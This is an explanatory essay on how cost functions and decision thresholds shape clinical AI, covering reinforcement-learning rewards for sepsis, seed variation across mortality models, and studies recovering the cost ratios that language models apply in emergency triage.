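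There are also signs that none of the versions should guide treatment. For patients with mild organ failure, two versions of the program recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors did. For the sickest patients, the same two versions rarely recommended the high doses that doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the program did not properly account for how ill patients were.

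Later studies have separated the effect of the reward from that of other choices more carefully. Tan and colleagues used the same learning method, network and settings for every reward. Compared with the usual rewards, the reward they learned from discharge summaries appeared to affect patients' recovery more than their survival.

*medR* (2026) proposes a reward based on patients' physical condition during treatment. It found that a reward based only on death gave the worst results in both sepsis and ventilation tasks. It suggests that survival is a noisy signal of treatment quality, because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. This is a reason to train a program on something other than death, but it doesn't mean the other measures matter more to patients.

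Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should make sensitivity to the reward one of their main analyses, rather than a minor check at the end. If small changes to the reward lead to very different treatments, Zhao writes, "the study has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Zhao places such checks in the fourth of six stages of evidence, after estimating a program's benefits from old records and before trying it in a hospital. Zhao also advises against using a large penalty to represent something a program must never do, since the program may incur the penalty when a gain elsewhere outweighs it.

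Zhao's proposal would make it clearer how much a study's results depend on its weights. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that researchers should also train the program several times with each reward. A difference between the results from two rewards means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs with the same reward.

Lu and colleagues also suggest looking for situations where programs trained in different ways agree, and having experts examine those recommendations first. These situations would be like that of the patient with a 40% risk of the invented disease, who gets treatment under every cost function in the table. Agreement doesn't prove a recommendation is right, because all the programs learn from the same records and could make the same mistake.

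### Two hundred models with the same cost function

Treatment can also vary when everyone agrees on the cost function. Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 models to predict deaths in hospital among intensive care patients. The models differed only in the random seed, a number that determines details such as the network's starting values. They performed almost identically overall, with an average AUC of 0.862 on new patients and a standard deviation of 0.003.

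The models' highest and lowest estimates for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. If a patient's estimates for the invented disease ranged from 5% to 62.5%, the lowest would lead to no treatment under all four cost functions and the highest would lead to treatment under all four, so the choice of seed would matter more for this patient than the choice of ethical weights.

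A hospital could average the 200 predictions. Dominitz and Manski note that someone who maximises expected welfare needs only the average probability, so the spread would not change their decision. Dusenberry and colleagues object that an average on its own hides the disagreement from the doctor. Knowing about the disagreement is useful if the doctor can act on it, for example by ordering a test or asking a colleague. Collecting more records of similar patients could also improve the models.

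The team needed a cost function to study decisions as well as predictions. They considered a full one too difficult to design because it would require expert knowledge and a cost-benefit analysis, so they set a minimum sensitivity, requiring each model to identify at least 70% of the patients who died. For each model, they then chose the threshold that met this requirement with the highest precision, which is the share of flagged patients who died. Expressed as a cost function, this rule gives an infinite cost to any threshold that misses more than 30% of deaths, and otherwise a lower cost to higher precision. Even with thresholds set this way, the models agreed about some patients and disagreed about others.

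The rule avoids stating a cost ratio but still implies one. Suppose all 1,000 patients in the testing example have both tests. The combined results sort them into four groups:

| Risk in group | Sick | Well | 70% sensitivity | 75% sensitivity | Health alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 72 | 9 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 18.2% | 18 | 81 | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| 9.0% | 8 | 81 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |
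| 0.3% | 2 | 729 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |

Treating only the first group reaches 72% of sick patients, which meets the 70% requirement with the highest precision. This leaves a group with an 18.2% risk untreated, which makes sense only if missing a sick patient is at most 4.5 times as bad as treating a well one. In the running example, it is 15 times as bad. The rule loses 22.8 QALYs compared with the treatments that are best for health. Raising the requirement to 75% changes the treatment of 99 patients and reduces the loss to 3.9 QALYs. A hospital that sets a minimum sensitivity should therefore calculate the cost ratio that this minimum implies for its own patients.

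The random seed can also affect which patients get less accurate predictions. Dusenberry and colleagues found that models that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44. Predictions also varied more for older patients, who were more likely to die. The 200 models performed almost equally well overall, so someone choosing among them by overall performance could favor one group of patients over another without noticing.

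## The cost ratios that language models act on

A language model that advises patients whether to go to hospital or wait acts as if it had a cost ratio, even if nobody has given it one. Emergency triage can reveal this ratio because a model can make two clear mistakes, missing an emergency or sending someone to hospital unnecessarily.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 variants with different details, such as the patient's race and sex. The service had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

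Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses came from only four cases of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Case | Emergency department | Doctor within 24 to 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 3 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 1 | 15 |
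| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |

In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the service missed no emergencies. Its explanations for the asthma case identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. This looks more like a judgement about how much risk to accept than a gap in medical knowledge.

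OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a related objection. They gave one variant of each of the 60 cases to six other models, and changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as under-triage was:

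| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | 21% | 50% |

In the bottom right cell, every miss was advice that the scorers classed as a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Much of this advice was to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The scorers had to reduce such advice to one letter. A physician who checked some of the answers also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient.

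The 52% therefore depends heavily on the answer format and on a disputed label. This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it themselves. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 5 of 16 patients with ketoacidosis when it had their test results, while the six other models sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department every time, in every format.

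### Recovering a ratio from a model's answers

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to separate a model's estimate of risk from its weighing of the two mistakes. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs.
2. In a separate conversation, ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.
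3. Find the probability at which the answers switch from no to yes.
4. Convert that threshold to a cost ratio.

A ratio of 10:1, where missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, means referring patients whose risk of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A ratio of 1:10 raises that threshold to 10/11, or about 91%.

Real answers rarely switch at one exact point, so the researchers fit a curve. In an earlier paper, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, give a general formula. For two actions, it becomes

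ln(chance of referring / chance of not referring) = p × M − (1 − p) × V,

where M is the cost of a missed emergency and V the cost of an unnecessary visit. If the line that best fits a model's answers is 22p − 2, then V is 2 and M is 20. The ratio is 10:1, and the model is equally likely to give either answer at p = 2/22, which is again 1 in 11. Multiplying M and V by five would only make the switch sharper.

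Asking a model for its cost ratio is easier than inferring the ratio from its decisions, but the answer is unreliable. The earlier paper tested this on four diagnosis tasks in which models could also defer the decision. With minimal reasoning, the costs GPT-5 reported matched 24% of its decisions, compared with 82% for the costs recovered from its behaviour. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%.

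### Default ratios and stated ratios

Yamin and colleagues tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, which makes 18 configurations. Reasoning here means the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. They used two sets of cases:

| | Main set | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 576 | 1,248 |
| Emergencies | 64 | 640 |
| What counts as an emergency | Physicians agreed on immediate emergency care | Also cases where a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours might be enough |
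| AUC of four models with high reasoning | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88–0.94 |

The models ranked patients by urgency very well. The main set's 64 emergencies are variants of the same four cases, so they are weaker evidence of this than 64 separate cases would be. The expanded set contains 40 different emergency cases, so its lower figures are probably more reliable.

When no costs were stated, the other model families in the main comparison (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5) caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies in the main set and referred 12 to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and referred about 10%. Since all the models ranked patients well, Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how each model weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals.

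In all 18 configurations, the default ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and others strongly. The ratios also changed with the level of reasoning, so a hospital that lowered it to save money could unintentionally change how many patients it sends to the emergency department.

The team then stated seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered the ratio that each configuration actually followed.

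| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Hardly moved from a high ratio |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

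Adjusting the cost ratio too little in response to an instruction can matter more for very high ratios than for very low ones, or the reverse. If a model acts on 20:1 when the instruction is 100:1, its threshold is 4.8% instead of 1%, which affects only patients with low risks. If it acts on 1:2 when the instruction is 1:10, its threshold is 67% instead of 91%, so it sends more people to hospital than the instruction calls for, which is usually the safer mistake.

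### What a ratio cannot explain

Stating a cost ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 increased the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 50% in the main set, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms, so this result doesn't fit the idea that the default behaviour was just a badly chosen threshold.

ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, shows a similar gap. At its false alarm rate of about 10%, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so no single cost ratio accounts for all its misses. Yamin and colleagues suggest that it may not have followed a consistent ratio. They could not check because the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions and safeguards. The questions also differed,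 because ChatGPT Health could choose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, a tempting compromise that a yes-or-no question does not offer.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated: they did not match how often patients really needed emergency care. If a model gives a 20% probability to a group of patients of whom 60% have an emergency, and refers patients from 20% upwards, it appears to have a cautious ratio of 4:1. But the actual risk at its threshold is 60%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.67:1. The recovered ratio therefore describes how a model's referrals relate to its own probabilities, and is little guide to patients' actual risk unless someone has checked those probabilities.

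Newer models also appear to differ in more than their values. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time and over-triaged 5.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had rates of 9.3% and 6.7%, and Grok 4.1 had 13.3% and 7.3%. ChatGPT-5.5 therefore had the lowest rate of both errors. If the models differed only in their cost ratios, the one that under-triaged least should have over-triaged most.

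### Four older models that often misused the costs

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The study tested two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The models used descriptions of 768 women from a diabetes dataset to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings.

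The team first looked for the relevant information inside the models. A simple classifier using the models' internal values could predict who had diabetes with an AUC of about 0.83, as well as standard prediction programs on these data. It could also identify whether the prompt had made missed cases or false alarms the more costly mistake. This second result is partly trivial, since the two kinds of prompt contain different words.

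The models usually didn't use this information correctly. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push a model towards "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount should push it towards "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved the right way in both cases. These were larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased it. When told that a missed diagnosis was "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", the larger Qwen model moved towards "low" as X increased. In eight combinations, the models reacted mostly to the size of the number, regardless of which mistake it applied to.

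### Why the two results differ

The older models had to answer with one word, so they couldn't work through a calculation first. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small but recent models on decisions in medicine, finance and other fields. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. When they worked through the problem first, the rate fell to between 5 and 8% for three of the more capable models, though the others still made many mistakes. Age alone therefore doesn't explain the older models' failures. GPT-5.4's success with minimal reasoning suggests that a capable enough model needs less reasoning.

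The tasks also differed in difficulty and in what the model had to judge. Predicting diabetes from eight measurements is harder than recognising most emergencies. The label "high risk" is also ambiguous, as it was in the blood clot guidelines, and a model could reasonably treat it as a description of the patient that should not depend on costs. By contrast, the triage question was about what the patient should do, and the prompt with stated costs included an instruction to minimise the expected cost.

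Liu and colleagues used a stricter test than the triage study, checking whether a model distinguished a cost ratio of 20:1 from 2:1 and still did so when the wording changed. The triage study compared ratios across a much wider range and used one wording for the costs, plus a version that stated the threshold directly. GPT-5.4 might pass the stricter test, but the triage results do not show that it would.

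The two studies are compatible if small models can register information that they don't use in their answers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in three small models. The models' internal values distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, but the signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. Neither study altered the internal values to see whether the answers changed, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

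### An instruction or an external threshold

A hospital can easily impose a cost ratio by writing it into the prompt, and can easily change it for an individual patient, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. Naming an ethical theory instead of a number may be even less reliable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to apply one theory to several versions of the same dilemma and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons.

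The alternative is to ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold outside it. Yamin and colleagues propose fitting this threshold to a modest number of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Suppose that a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and its clinicians review 200 invented cases:

| Model's stated probability | Emergencies | Other patients |
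|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 119 |
| 10% | 8 | 22 |
| 30% | 12 | 13 |
| 80% | 24 | 1 |

The formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or 16.7%, so the hospital would refer only the bottom two groups. It would miss 9 emergencies and refer 14 people unnecessarily, at a cost of 9 × 5 + 14 = 59. If it also referred the 10% group, it would miss only 1 emergency and refer 36 people unnecessarily, at a cost of 41. A lower threshold is better because 27% of that group had an emergency, not 10%.

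A 10% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 9:1, so to get the results it wants from a ratio of 5:1, this hospital should either apply the 10% threshold itself or write 9:1 in the prompt. Writing 9:1 works only if the model follows stated ratios closely. A Claude model might need a more extreme ratio because it adjusts too little to the one it is given.

An external threshold also keeps the costs from influencing the model's probability. In the study of small models, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities shifted once the prompt mentioned payoffs, by much more than they normally vary between answers. But the quality of the fitted threshold depends on the reviewed cases. If 4 patients in the 10% group had had an emergency instead of 8, the higher threshold would have been better. A new version of the model could also change how its probabilities relate to the real risks, so the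 hospital would need to repeat the review after each update.

A third option for hospitals that need a small model on their own computers is to train it on worked calculations. After this training, three of the six small models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form. They did worse when the form was unfamiliar, such as a bet or an insurance premium.

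### Models given prices in money

A hospital that uses a price per QALY can convert it to a cost ratio before instructing the model. For the invented disease, the 21.3% threshold at £25,000 per QALY corresponds to a ratio of 3.7:1, which is the only number the hospital has to give the model.

There is less evidence on how models respond to prices themselves. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a diagnostic program trained with a charge for each test. The charges were in points with no fixed value in money, unlike MAI-DxO's bill in dollars, and most were between 0 and 1. When the researchers raised the charge for a full blood count to 10, the share of cases in which the program ordered one fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. Its main accuracy score fell from 84.1 to 81.9. The program clearly responded to the charge, but the saving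 would have meant some wrong diagnoses for patients.

Models' choices also imply prices for inconvenience. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf, and fitted a curve to find the amount at which each switched from refusing to accepting. The average was about €5 for an hour's wait and €193 for moderate pain. The amounts were considerably higher for Claude and GPT-4o than for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek. The study used everyday choices and older models, so these amounts should not guide medical decisions, but the same method could estimate a model's price for a painful test.

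A patient's own money worries may have little effect on a model's advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, mentioning obstacles such as limited insurance did not significantly change the advice, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real effect. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements about cost and five other concerns to two cases and gave them to four models. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. Basu reported significant shifts for some concerns but not for cost, though a study with only two cases could easily have missed one.

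### Who would have to set the ratio

Yamin and colleagues argue that no cost ratio is right everywhere. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a worried parent at midnight could reasonably choose different ones. A hospital can give the decision to a committee that knows how long its patients wait and what happens to those it sends home. A consumer service has no such committee, so the company sets the ratio, either deliberately or by releasing a model with its default ratio. The user bears most of the harm from a missed emergency, while an unnecessary visit burdens both the user and other patients, who wait longer. Users and health services therefore both have reason to want the company to publish its ratio.

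Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. Researchers tested six small models before and after training them, using prompts that left out one cost, both or neither. Before training, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11 to 43% of direct answers. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six.

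Asking for more information can also do harm, because a patient with a real emergency loses time answering questions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) let three models choose between deciding, asking for more information and leaving the decision to someone else. Given the same cases, any two models chose differently 34 to 62% of the time. If a committee set only the cost ratio between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits, the model's default would determine whether it decides, asks or defers.

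It would also have to decide what counts as an emergency. Unlike having the disease in the running example, needing emergency care depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is why physicians could agree on the asthma patient's condition and still disagree about the label. A threshold fitted to such labels reflects the reviewers' cost ratio as well as the hospital's. Reviewers could avoid this by recording what happened to each patient, such as whether the asthma patient needed a ventilator within two days, and letting the committee judge how much risk is acceptable.
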